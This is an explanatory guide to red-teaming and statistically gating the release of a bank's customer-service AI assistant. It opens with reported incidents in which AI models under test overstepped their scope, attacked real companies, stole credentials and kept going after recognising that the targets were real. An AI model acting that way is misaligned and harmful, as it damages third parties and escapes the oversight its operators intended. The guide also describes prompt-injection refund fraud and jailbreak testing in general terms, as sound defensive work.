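In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target and instead attacked a real company whose web address matched the fictional name. It obtained passwords and access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, it eventually identified the system as real in its written reasoning, but this did not make it stop. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, where 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used stolen credentials to get further into that company's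 systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic found the incidents within two days of starting its review, but the earliest dated from April. The two organisations it had reached by July 30 had not noticed anything. Anthropic considers the cause closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' training, though it also says Mythos 5 went further than it should have. When it published the disclosure, it was still discussing an independent review with METR, which evaluates AI systems.

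Anthropic thinks Claude would probably have stayed off the internet if the instructions had said clearly which systems were in scope. Clear instructions are easy to write, but the bank should not depend on them. In SC Media's *Anthropic Claude models compromised 3 companies during testing*, Collin Hogue-Spears of the security firm Black Duck says that a model's own judgement cannot serve as containment. He recommends test networks that block all outgoing connections by default and log every attempt.

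The bank rents its model, so it has to allow one connection to the provider and block all others. Before each test, someone should try to reach an outside website and the live payment system from the test machine. If either attempt succeeds, the test does not start. During the run, a person watches the connection log and can stop the test. Any outside supplier that runs scenarios for the bank has to pass the same checks.

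## Which findings block a release

After the sweep and the scenarios, the bank has a long hit log and two sets of success rates. Before these results can block the release, the team has to decide which hits are real, how much harm each could do and what limit applies to it.

### From a hit to a finding

Suppose the sweep makes 40,000 calls to the new assistant and the detectors mark 2% of the replies as hits. The team reads the 800 hits and discards 560 as detector mistakes. The other 240 come from 70 prompts, which exploit nine weaknesses, including one that lets a stranger get a refund.

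The team merges hits that a single fix would stop. Thirty wordings of the same fake complaint count as one finding. A refund obtained by email and one obtained through a merchant's payment description stay separate, because a fix for one may leave the other open. Merging shortens the list of findings but doesn't change the success rate, which is still 240 ÷ 40,000, or 0.6%.

A finding also has to be reproducible. Microsoft pays rewards for vulnerabilities in Copilot, its AI assistant, only if they work on the latest, fully patched version and the report gives clear steps. For the bank, the equivalent of that version is the exact configuration it proposes to release.

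Findings are harder to reproduce with a language model because an attack may work only some of the time. *The 40-Prompt Production Gate*, a guide to a one-day test for product teams, tells testers to re-run failed or unclear cases once. If a team deleted every failure that did not recur, it would lose an attack that works 20% of the time in four cases out of five. Testers do not re-run passes, so the errors would all make release more likely.

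The bank can avoid this by separating whether an attack worked from how often it works. An unauthorised refund in the test ledger shows that the attack worked, and replaying it only measures how often. Someone has to read the model's reply before counting a hit that rests only on a detector's verdict.

### Rating severity

The team then rates each finding by the harm it does, how easy it is to exploit and how many accounts or payments it can reach. These are invented examples.

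| Finding | Harm | Ease | Reach | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund to a stranger | $200 each time | One email | Anyone, repeatedly | Critical |
| Another customer's address in a reply | Exposure of personal data | 40 revised emails | Any customer | Critical |
| False promise of compensation | Staff time and goodwill | Three emails | The sender's own case | Medium |
| Disclosure of the system prompt | Slight, as it holds no secrets | One email | Anyone | Low |

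The second finding stays critical despite the extra work, since a program can write and send 40 emails at little cost.

Security teams usually rate software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. The score depends on how an attacker reaches the system, how difficult the attack is, what access it requires, and how much it damages confidentiality, integrity and availability. CVSS works well when the assistant passes an attacker's text to a database that runs it as a command. It works badly when an attacker gets the assistant to pay a wrong refund of $200. The assistant is allowed to pay refunds, so the attacker breaks no access control, and a single $200 error looks like minor damage. CVSS also doesn't account for an attack that works 3% of the time but takes almost no effort to repeat.

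Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, tested CVSS and three other conventional scoring schemes on 56 published attacks, eight from each of seven types. The scores varied little between attacks, so they gave little help in deciding which to deal with first. Schemes with more general scoring factors separated the attacks better.

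Three language models assigned the scores. The researchers reviewed the models' reasoning and averaged their scores, which can itself reduce variation. They also checked the method on nine known software flaws. The models' CVSS ratings matched the official ones exactly for seven flaws, but their ratings under SSVC, a scheme that sorts flaws by the response they need, matched for only one. The researchers attribute some differences to a decline in how actively attackers exploit the flaws. The narrow spread of scores is a reason to distrust CVSS rankings of attacks on models, though human experts might have produced a wider spread.

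Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023) extended the company's existing severity scale to cover vulnerabilities that arise from using AI. Microsoft rates the theft of a model according to the model's data category, as Critical for a confidential model, Important for one in general use, and Low for a public one. The bank could rate leaks of customer data in the same way, but it would need a separate rule for payments.

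The other scheme is for agents. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates the current version to March 19, 2026. OWASP starts with the CVSS score and adds an uplift for what the agent can do:

uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (F ÷ 10) × T

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × M

F is the sum of ten ratings, each 0, 0.5 or 1, for features such as autonomy, access to tools and long-term memory. T is 1 if attackers already use the exploit, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if the weakness is theoretical. M is 1 for weak or absent protection, 0.83 for partial protection and 0.67 for strong protection. A score of 7 or more is High, and 9 or more is Critical.

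Suppose the refund finding has a CVSS score of 5.3 and the assistant's features add up to 4.5. With a working demonstration, the uplift is 2.1 and the final score is 7.4, which is High. If the assessor judges the bank's protection to be partial, the score drops to 6.1, which is Medium. Strong protection sets M to 0.67, a value OWASP calls provisional. No finding can then score above 6.7, so a rule that blocked High and Critical findings would never stop a release. An attack that succeeded against the full application has already got past the bank's protections, so the bank should set M to 1 for such findings.

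The scheme also does a poor job of separating serious findings from one another. In OWASP's ten worked examples, the CVSS scores range from Low to Critical, but the final scores are all High or Critical. The score for an attack that gradually changes an assistant's goals rises from 2.1 to 7.1. High scores are partly expected, since OWASP chose ten important risks and assumed no effective protection. The larger problem for a release gate is that the formula leaves out the attack success rate, and most of the ten features describe the application rather than the model. The old and new models would therefore often get the same score for the same weakness, even if the attack worked ten times as often on one of them.

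### Why one overall score is unsafe

OWASP tells assessors not to average severity scores, because the scale ranks findings but the gaps between scores have no fixed meaning. Success rates can be averaged, but the average can still mislead. In this invented example, the bank makes 200 attempts in each category.

| Category | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 24 (12%) | 8 (4%) |
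| Encoded instructions | 20 (10%) | 6 (3%) |
| System prompt disclosure | 16 (8%) | 8 (4%) |
| Another customer's data | 0 (0%) | 0 (0%) |
| Refund fraud | 2 (1%) | 12 (6%) |
| All attempts | 62 (6.2%) | 34 (3.4%) |

The overall attack success rate falls by almost half, but refund fraud succeeds six times as often. Under an overall limit of 5%, the old model would fail and the new one would pass. A thief would concentrate on refund fraud rather than divide attacks evenly among the five categories. A thousand fraudulent emails would yield about $2,000 from the old model and $12,000 from the new one.

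Giving refund fraud more weight would reveal some increases but not others. If it counted five times as much as each other category, the score would worsen from 3.9% to 4.6%, revealing the problem. But if refund fraud had risen to 4% instead of 6%, the weighted score would have improved to 3.4% even though refund fraud had quadrupled. *Red Team Automation*, a chapter of an online handbook for testers, advises teams to set a "Security Score" and never let it go down. A team that followed this advice could approve the new model in the table.

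### Four kinds of blocking rule

The bank can combine four kinds of rule, each applied to separate categories or scenarios.

Zero tolerance means that one confirmed critical finding blocks the release. This catches rare attacks that a percentage threshold could miss, such as a single refund in 200 emails, which is a rate of only 0.5%. The *OWASP LLM Security Testing Checklist (2026)*, a practitioner's guide organized around OWASP's list of risks, applies this rule to both High and Critical findings. One of its must-pass items requires repeated jailbreak attempts to fail, but it doesn't say how many attempts to make. A model that fails 0.5% of the time has about a 37% chance of passing 200 independent attempts and a 78% chance of passing 50. A team under pressure can therefore pass by testing less, or by rating a critical finding one step lower. The attempt limit in the scenario record prevents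 the first, and the bank can prevent the second by having someone who isn't responsible for the release date rate severity.

A ceiling on the success rate in each category, as in Chishti and colleagues' contracts, suits harms that the bank can tolerate occasionally but not often, such as false promises of compensation. Like Promptfoo's fixed alarm level, it misses any deterioration that stays below the limit, such as a rise from 1% to 4% under a 5% ceiling. Ceilings are also stricter in small categories, where a single failure can exceed them. *The 40-Prompt Production Gate* has five prompts in each of its eight families, so one failure is a rate of 20%, and a 5% ceiling would allow none.

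A "no worse than the current model" rule would catch the rise from 1% to 4%. It is also the easiest rule to justify when nobody knows what an acceptable rate would be. But it permits any faults the current model already has. If the rule allows each release to be one percentage point worse, to allow for chance variation, a 2% rate can become 7% after five releases. To prevent this gradual decline, the bank can compare each candidate with the best results it has approved as well as the latest. For critical scenarios, it needs to compare individual attacks, because equal averages can hide negative flips.

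With a hold zone, a person reviews results close to a limit. Without one, a ceiling of 5% on 200 attempts would pass a model with 10 successes and block one with 11. Reviewers may approve nearly everything that reaches them, though, especially near a deadline. *The 40-Prompt Production Gate* includes a similar outcome called "Conditional" for contained problems such as weak wording. The team must open a ticket and assign an owner, and the product may ship if someone explicitly accepts the risk. Unless the team also limits the number of conditional results, it could release a product with dozens of them. The bank can block a release by default if it is still on hold after five working days.

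### Maiorano's gate over 38 runs

Maiorano's gate for a marketing assistant combines minimum standards with a hold zone. Maiorano published the results of every run, so readers can see how much each limit affected the gate's decisions.

| Measure | Limit | Rejection line (70% of limit) | Results over 38 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | At least 80% | 56% | 91.5–100% |
| Context kept across a conversation | At least 90% | 63% | 100% |
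| Response time, 95th percentile | Under 15 seconds | Unclear | 8.0–14.6 seconds |
| Safety tests passed | At least 95% | 66.5% | 96–100% |
| Answers with evidence, where required | At least 80% | 56% | 50–100% |

The runs covered more than 20 internal releases in four weeks. The gate promoted 36 builds, held none and rejected two. Both rejections came at the start of the series, when only 50% of the answers that needed evidence cited any. The two rejected builds scored 97% on safety, as did many promoted builds.

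Maiorano then recalculated the decisions with one measure removed at a time. Without the evidence measure, the gate would have promoted both rejected builds, whereas removing the safety measure changed no decisions. The study therefore shows that a limit on evidence can catch broken citations, but it tests neither the safety limit nor the hold zone, where no build landed. Maiorano calls the two rejected builds severe regressions, but the recalculation seems to count a build as severe because the full gate rejected it, so it can't independently confirm that the rejections were correct.

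A 95% safety limit allows one failure in twenty. If the bank applied it to refund fraud, 1,000 hostile emails could produce 50 refunds worth $10,000, and the model would still pass the gate. Maiorano describes the limit as near-zero tolerance with some room for borderline requests and suggests at least 99% for clinical systems, but bases neither number on an estimate of harm.

The team based several of the other limits on its own earlier results. Task success had been about 92–95%, so the team set the limit at 80% to leave a margin. It set the response-time limit at the point where its own testers gave up waiting. Limits like these can help detect when something has broken compared with normal, but not whether normal was good enough.

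The published pseudocode also treats a low value as bad for every measure, even response time, where lower is better. As written, it would reject a build that answered in 8 seconds because 8 is below 70% of 15. A bank that copied it for attack success rates would block its safest models.

Maiorano also compared the gate with human judgement. Two people rated 60 individual answers, 20 that the gate had failed and 40 that it had passed, without seeing its verdicts. The paper reports Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

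κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. One evaluator agreed with the gate on 66.7% of the answers, for a kappa (κ) of 0.167. The other agreed on 63.3% (κ = 0.000), which is no better than chance. The two evaluators agreed with each other on 83.3% (κ = 0.359).

Much of the disagreement arose because the gate failed answers for reasons a person can't see by reading the text. It failed 16 of the 20 answers for slowness and four for problems with routing or measurement. The gate also wrongly passed some answers. A judging model reviewed the same 60 answers and rejected nine that the gate had passed, for faults such as invented product features and incomplete replies. None of the 20 failed answers involved a successful attack, so the check gives the bank almost no information about how well the gate would judge attacks.

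### Setting a limit from the harm

Practitioner guides often give limits without deriving them. *Red Team Automation* proposes an attack success rate below 5%, a refusal rate above 98% for harmful requests and zero tolerance for critical jailbreaks. Its diagram blocks a build when the attack success rate exceeds 5%, but its sample policy only issues a warning. The chapter also suggests running an attack 20 times and requiring a refusal rate above 95%, which allows no failures because 19 refusals out of 20 is exactly 95%. Its sample program prints a warning when no tests have run but still approves the build.

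For harms that it can tolerate occasionally, the bank can work out a ceiling from the loss it is prepared to accept:

ceiling = acceptable loss ÷ (expected attacks × cost of one success)

Suppose the bank expects 2,000 attempts a month to extract a false promise of compensation, each success costs $50 in staff time and goodwill, and the bank will accept a loss of $1,000 a month. The highest acceptable success rate is then 1,000 ÷ (2,000 × 50), or 1%. At the conventional threshold of 5%, the bank would lose $5,000 a month. The number of attempts is a guess, and it may grow once attackers learn that the attack works. But colleagues can challenge the guess and revise it after an incident, which is harder to do with a 5% threshold that nobody derived.

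### When the current model fails too

A rule that blocks a release if any attack succeeds can keep a more vulnerable model in production. For example, if an attack obtains a refund in 3% of attempts on the current model and 1% on the replacement, the rule blocks the replacement even though it resists the attack better.

The failure on the current model is already a security problem, so the bank shouldn't wait for the release to act on it. The quickest remedy is often to reduce what the assistant can do. For findings whose severity comes mostly from the agent's powers, OWASP recommends limiting autonomy, tools and memory or adding human oversight, because fixing the technical flaw alone would barely reduce the risk. The bank could require staff to approve every refund on both models, then repeat the scenario. If no refund gets through without approval, the replacement can pass. To release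 the replacement with the weakness unfixed, the bank needs a waiver, and the comparison should show that the replacement is no worse than the current model in any critical scenario.

If a release is blocked near the old model's retirement date, the bank cannot keep using the old model for long. Before testing starts, the bank should decide whether it would instead choose a different model, run a restricted assistant or send the emails to staff. It should also test any restricted version alongside the full one. Otherwise, on the last day, the bank may have to either approve the new model or accept an outage.

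### Tuning to the gate

Engineers who know the attacks and the limits can pass the gate without making the assistant safer. They might add a filter for a phrase that appears in the test emails, or tell the model to refuse a particular kind of complaint. Maiorano acknowledges that the evidence measure has this weakness, since a program that checks for signs of a citation can accept text that only resembles one.

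Repeated runs have a similar effect. If a weak model has a 30% chance of passing by luck, a team that runs the test three times and keeps the best result has about a 66% chance of passing (1 − 0.7³). The bank can prevent this by recording every run and allowing a rerun only after a change to the product or a documented fault in the test.

Maiorano argues that the marketing team did not overfit its tests, because task success tended to fall as the team expanded the collection from 59 to 133 tests. If the team had been writing tests that its assistant would pass, the success rate should have stayed level or risen. This is reasonable evidence about ordinary tasks but weaker evidence about security, because the safety score showed no clear trend.

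A more direct check is to keep some attacks secret. The security team writes two sets aimed at the same weaknesses, gives one to the engineers and runs the other only at the gate. If attacks succeed 1% of the time in the known set and 8% in the secret one, the engineers have probably fixed the examples instead of the weaknesses. Engineers learn the secret attacks as they investigate failures, so the security team has to keep replacing them.

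The bank can publish the limits internally. *The 40-Prompt Production Gate* recommends putting them in the release checklist so that nobody can change them unnoticed between releases.

### Decisions for the bank's assistant

The table combines these rules and uses invented figures. If several rows match, the strictest decision applies. The rules are the same whatever the retirement date.

| Result for the new model | Decision |
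|---|---|
| Confirmed unauthorised refund, leak of another customer's data or skipped identity check | Block |
| The same critical finding on both models | Block the full version, and consider a restricted version that passes the scenario |
| Critical hit that nobody has yet confirmed or dismissed | Hold until triage is complete |
| False promises of compensation in more than 1% of attempts | Block |
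| System prompt disclosure in more than 5% of attempts | Block |
| Rate below its ceiling but more than one percentage point above the current model or the best approved result | Hold |
| Known attacks fail but secret attacks on the same weakness succeed | Hold, or block if the finding is critical |
| Missing scenario, or more than 2% unusable replies in any probe | Block until the tests are complete |
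| Honest refund requests fail more often than on the current model | Hold |
| Medium findings only, with every rate within its limit | Pass to sign-off with an owner, a due date and a plan for each finding |
| No open findings and every rate within its limit | Pass to sign-off |

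## How many tests a threshold needs

The bank's blocking rules compare measured success rates with limits, but the measured rate varies between runs of the same model. Suppose the bank tries 100 times to extract the system prompt and blocks the release if more than five attempts succeed. A model with a true success rate of 4% should pass, but the gate will block it about 21% of the time. If the bank ran the test twice, the verdicts would differ about a third of the time (2 × 0.79 × 0.21).

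Part of the variation comes from randomness in the model's answers. In one test in *The Instability of Safety* (2025), the verdict on a single reply from Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority verdict over 20 replies for 92.5% of prompts. Using three replies raised agreement to 95%. But a majority verdict is too lenient for a security gate, because it would count an attack that works six times in 20 as a failed attack. Chishti and colleagues leave open how many runs are enough.

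The score also depends on which attacks happen to be in the test. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a test's questions as a sample from a much larger collection. A different sample would give a different score even if the model always repeated its answers. Lowering the temperature to get steadier results doesn't remove this variation, and Miller advises against it because it changes the behaviour under test. The bank should therefore test at the temperature its customers will get.

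### False blocks and false passes

If each of n independent attempts succeeds with probability p, and the gate allows at most c successes, the chance of passing is:

P(pass) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 0 to c

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The table applies the formula to a model with a true rate of 4%, which the bank would accept, and to one with a true rate of 8%, which it would reject.

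| Attempts | Successes allowed | Chance of blocking the 4% model | Chance of passing the 8% model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 21% | 18% |
| 200 | 11 | 11% | 12% |
| 400 | 22 | 5% | 3% |

With 100 attempts, moving the limit only exchanges one error for the other. More attempts reduce both.

A percentage limit can therefore become stricter or looser when the number of tests changes. Maiorano's gate required a 95% safety pass rate while the collection grew from 59 tests to 133. Suppose, for illustration, that all of them were safety tests. With 59 tests, the limit allows two failures, and an application with a true failure rate of 4% would fail the gate in 42% of runs. With 133 tests, the limit allows six failures, and the same application would fail in 28% of runs. The bank should write its limits as counts, such as "at most 22 successes in 400 attempts", and recalculate them whenever it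 adds tests.

### When no attack succeeds

A model with a true success rate of p gets through n independent attempts without a single success with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound on the true rate:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If the true rate were above the bound, a clean run would happen less than 5% of the time.

| Attempts, none successful | 95% upper bound |
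|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 520 | 0.57% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

If none of 200 test emails obtains a refund, the true success rate could still be 1.5%. At that rate, 1,000 fraudulent emails would bring in 15 refunds, or $3,000.

The usual formula for an error margin, ±1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) with the measured rate as p, fails here because it gives a margin of zero when no attack succeeds. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated thousands of small tests with known true values. Even with 100 questions, 95% intervals from this formula contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals, which standard statistical software can calculate. The bound in the table comes from the exact, or Clopper-Pearson, method. Bowyer and colleagues find that method too cautious, but for a security gate it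 is better to overestimate the risk than to underestimate it.

A clean run should reassure the bank less when the problem is rarer. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares an elevated attack success rate with half that rate. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, a clean run of 520 prompts is about 14 times as likely at the lower rate. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, it is only 1.3 times as likely, which is almost no evidence for the lower rate. Kaur works for the research arm of a security vendor and assumes the rates rather than measuring them, but the arithmetic holds for any vendor's product.

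The bound also covers only attacks like those in the test. Clean results on those attacks, however many, do not limit how often a method the testers never tried would succeed.

An adaptive attacker's attempts are not independent, so Kaur counts a whole campaign of them as one trial. If all 200 emails in the bank's refund scenario fail, the bank has one clean campaign and cannot use the 1.5% bound. Five independent clean campaigns, each run by a new tester starting from scratch, would give an upper bound of 45% on the chance that the next campaign succeeds.

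A clean campaign can still be strong evidence if the attacker breaks unacceptable assistants much more often than acceptable ones. Suppose it breaks 90% of unacceptable assistants and 10% of acceptable ones. Its failure then multiplies the odds that the assistant is acceptable by nine. If it breaks 90% of unacceptable assistants and 85% of acceptable ones, the factor is only 1.5. The bank can estimate the rate for unacceptable assistants by running the attacker on versions of the assistant it has deliberately weakened. The rate for acceptable assistants is harder to estimate because the bank first needs assistants it knows are acceptable.

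### Comparing the new model with the old

Suppose 20 of 500 attacks succeed on the old model and 30 of 500 on the new one. The rates are 4% and 6%. An approximate 95% interval for the difference is:

(p₂ − p₁) ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

This gives 2 points, with an interval from −0.7 to 4.7, so the new model could be slightly safer than the old one or more than twice as easy to attack.

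To detect a real difference between 4% and 6% with 80% power, meaning that the test finds it four times out of five, the bank needs:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

That is about 1,860 attacks per model. Smaller rates need more attacks. Kaur calculates that detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% takes about 3,700 prompts per model, even with a test that looks for change in only one direction. A test using AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, would detect that fall about 23% of the time.

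The bank needs fewer attacks if it runs the same ones on both models and compares the results attack by attack, because this pairing removes much of the variation due to some attacks being harder than others. Suppose 15 of the 500 attacks work on both models, five only on the old one and 15 only on the new one. The totals are still 20 and 30, but the interval narrows to between 0.3 and 3.7 points, so the bank has reasonable evidence that the new model is worse. For the same power, it needs about 780 attacks instead of 1,860. Miller recommends paired comparisons wherever possible, since they require no extra tests. They help only when the two models tend to fail on the same attacks.

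An interval that includes zero doesn't show that the models are equally safe. A bank that released every model without a statistically significant increase could pass almost any model by running few tests. It is safer to release a model only if the upper end of the interval falls below an agreed margin. If both models have a true rate of 4% and the margin is one percentage point, a one-sided test of this requirement at the 5% level needs about 4,750 unpaired attacks per model for 80% power.

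The bank's own rule needs fewer tests but is less reliable. It holds a release when the measured rate is more than one percentage point above the current model's. With 500 unpaired attacks per model, it would hold an equally safe model about 19% of the time and catch a rise from 4% to 6% about 74% of the time. These error rates are tolerable for a hold, because a person can order more tests, but would be poor for an automatic block.

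### Several replies to one prompt

All these formulas assume that the tests are independent. garak sends each prompt five times by default, and the five replies tend to agree, since a model that refuses a request once will probably refuse it again. Suppose the bank runs 60 prompts, gets 300 replies, and no attack succeeds. The upper bound on the true success rate is below 1% if all 300 replies are independent, but 4.9% if the five replies to each prompt always agree, because the bank then has only 60 independent results.

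The design effect measures how much information the repetition costs:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

effective number of tests = n ÷ design effect

Here m is the number of replies per prompt and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes, from 0 for unrelated replies to 1 for replies that always have the same outcome. If ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 3, so the 300 replies are equivalent to about 100 independent tests and the upper bound is about 3%. Kaur warns that using the reduced number in the formula for a clean run gives only an approximation. The bank cannot estimate ρ from a run with no successes, so it has to use earlier runs.

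Repeated replies still show how often a particular attack works, but they soon stop making the overall rate more precise. In Miller's example, where the questions' difficulty is evenly spread, two replies per question cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half. More replies can never cut it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

Different prompts can be related too, as when a scanner fills one template with many requests. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect on school maths problems. With 100 problems from 100 templates, the standard deviation of a small model's score was 2.7 percentage points. With ten problems from each of ten templates, it was 9.2 points. The 95% confidence intervals that treated the problems as independent contained the true score only 51% of the time.

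Clustering is sometimes much weaker. Qiu found a typical correlation of about 0.03 among coding tasks from the same software project, compared with about 0.74 for the maths templates, so the bank has to measure clustering among its own attacks. Its previous releases may be a good guide to the next one, because results from ten earlier coding systems predicted the typical spread of scores for 119 others to within 3% in most of the test plans. None of these tests involved attacks, which may cluster differently.

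Developers' reports often leave out the numbers a reader needs to make this correction. Kaur describes Anthropic's Claude 2 model card, which reports four harmful cases among 328 prompts. The 95% interval for the share of prompts with a harmful case is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five replies per prompt and did not report how many of the 1,640 replies were harmful, so readers cannot work out how often a user would receive a harmful reply. In a preliminary review of nine documents from leading developers, Kaur found only one harm measure that gave exact numbers of both failures and tests.

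### From one attempt to a hundred

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. But as with hit@5, this chance depends on how the successes are spread across the attacks.

| How the attacks succeed | Average success rate | Attacks that work at least once in 100 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Every attack works 1% of the time | 1% | 63% |
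| One attack in ten works 10% of the time, the rest never | 1% | 10% |
| One attack in a hundred always works, the rest never | 1% | 1% |

The 63% figure is a useful warning, but the real chance of success could be higher or lower. Repeating an attack doesn't help if it can never work. An attacker who learns from each failure can beat the 63% figure, which assumes independent attempts, because later attempts are more likely to succeed than the first. The bank may also notice hundreds of strange emails and block the sender.

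Chouldechova and colleagues show how much the spread matters. They sent 100 harmful requests to two Llama 2 models at various temperatures. A single try succeeded about 20% of the time at all except the highest temperatures. However, the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose with the temperature, because more of them had gained a small chance of success. In another test, they repeated 160 plain requests 50 times each at a very high temperature, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. In an earlier study, the best of 17 specialised jailbreak methods reached 88% on the same model. The two percentages are only roughly comparable, because the studies used different judges and some of the requests were not really harmful.

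It's possible to estimate the effect of many attempts from fewer. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that the success probabilities of different requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1. They fit the curve to n tries per request and predict the share of requests that would work within N tries:

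share at N = 1 − (1 − share at n) × (n/N)^α

α comes from the fitted curve, and the share rises faster when α is larger. If 20% of the bank's attacks work at least once in 100 tries and α is 0.1, the predicted share within 1,000 tries is 1 − 0.8 × 0.1^0.1, or about 36%.

The researchers tested this on 159 harmful requests, using three attack programs, two target models and two judges. They used 100 tries per request to predict the share of requests that would succeed within 1,000 tries, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which took each request's measured success rate as its true rate, was off by 12.04 points. It treats a request with no successes in 100 tries as one that can never succeed. But a request with a 0.5% chance per try will have no successes in 100 tries about 61% of the time, and is almost certain to succeed within 1,000.

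Which attack looks stronger can also depend on the number of tries. Against GPT-4.1-mini, randomly altering letters succeeded less often than a trained attack program on the first try but overtook it by the fifteenth. The ranking of two models under one attack could reverse in the same way. Both target models are now old, and the method assumes that attackers don't learn between tries. Feng and colleagues' formula is therefore better for planning a test than for replacing one.

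Judge errors also accumulate over repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly marks 2% of failed attempts as successes, and its errors are independent, 87% of attacks that never work will appear to have worked at least once in 100 attempts (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). Before the bank reports a result for many attempts, someone has to confirm at least one success for each attack it counts as successful.

### Correcting for the judge

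When the judge's error rates are known, the bank can correct the measured success rate. Sensitivity, another name for recall, is the share of successful attacks that the judge recognises, and specificity is the share of failed attacks that it correctly marks as failures. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the standard correction:

corrected rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

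With an observed rate of 8%, a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 98%, the corrected rate is 0.06 ÷ 0.68, or 8.8%. The correction is small because the successful attacks the judge misses lower the observed rate by 2.6 points, while its false alarms raise it by 1.8 points.

The result depends heavily on the specificity, because most attacks fail. At 99% specificity the corrected rate would be 10.1%, and at 96% it would be 6.1%. If the bank tests the judge on 50 failed attacks and it gets one wrong, the estimated specificity is 98%, with a 95% interval from about 89% to almost 100%. Any value below 92% would give a negative corrected rate, which is impossible. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction also becomes unstable when the denominator is small, as it is for a judge that does little better than guessing.

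The bank needs separate error rates for each model. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a case in which two kinds of judge often misclassified a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 as harmful but rarely made this mistake with other models. For rare attacks, checking the verdicts by hand is usually simpler than correcting the rate.

### Forty categories at once

If the bank tests 40 categories and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, an unchanged model will set off at least one alarm 87% of the time (1 − 0.95⁴⁰), assuming the categories are independent. The average will be two false alarms per release. Staff who see false alarms in almost every release may start to ignore alarms.

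The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of categories. Each category then gets 0.125%, and the chance of any false alarm stays below 5%. But the bank would need about 3,900 attacks per model in each category, instead of 1,860, to distinguish 4% from 6%. If it kept the old number, it would miss more real regressions.

*PresenceBench* (2026), which tests how models adapt to a user's state, includes a real example of this trade-off. One way of instructing the models led to six safety failures in 72 cases, compared with one in 72 for the plain version. The interval for the difference ran from −0.6 to 15.7 percentage points. If the two versions were equally safe, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 12% of the time, or 58% after correcting for several comparisons. *PresenceBench* does not claim that the instructions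 were harmful, which is sensible for research. A team deciding on a release would have good reason to run more tests, because the interval includes an increase of more than 15 points in the failure rate.

For the bank, a second test is usually better than a stricter first one. The bank can keep the 5% alarm in each category and use new attacks to retest any category that triggers it. If the second test also has a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance that an unchanged model fails both tests in any of the 40 categories is about 10%. The second test has to be larger than the first, because two tests with 80% power would together catch only 64% of real regressions. A confirmed unauthorised refund still blocks the release without a second test.

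### Choosing the number of tests and the limit together

For each harm, the bank first chooses two success rates, one at which it would be happy to release the model and one at which it must block it. For false promises of compensation, the acceptable loss gave a ceiling of 1%. The bank might decide that a model at 0.5% should almost always pass and one at 2% should almost always fail. It then tries different values of n and c in the formula for passing until both error rates are low enough. For unauthorised refunds, no success is acceptable, so c is zero and the bank only has to choose n.

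| | Unauthorised refund | False promise of compensation |
|---|---|---|
| Rate that the gate must stop | 1% | 2% |
| Rate that should pass | 0% | 0.5% |
| Independent attempts | 299 | 600 |
| Successes allowed | 0 | 6 |
| Chance of passing a model at the first rate | 5% | 4% |
| Chance of blocking a model at the second rate | 0% | 3% |

A model whose true rate is between the two rates could pass or fail. One with a true rate of 1% would pass the second test about 61% of the time. The refund test uses separate attacks fixed in advance, and the bank also runs its adaptive campaigns.

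The 5% chance of a wrong pass is only a convention. Kaur instead bases the required strength of evidence on how much worse it is to release an unsafe model than to delay a release unnecessarily. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad, and the bank considers rates of 1% and 0.5% equally likely before testing, it needs 915 clean tests. For rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, it needs 9,204.

Next, the bank increases n to allow for related attacks. If its 600 attempts consist of 120 ideas in five wordings each, and results for wordings of the same idea have a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1.8. The bank therefore needs 1,080 attempts, or 216 ideas in five wordings each. Writing 600 separate ideas would also work but would take much more effort.

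To support a claim that the refund rate is below 0.01%, the bank would need almost 30,000 clean attempts, which may be more than it can run. In that case, it can make a weaker claim and record the actual bound, or limit the harm in another way, such as requiring staff to approve refunds. It should not lower n while keeping the original claim.

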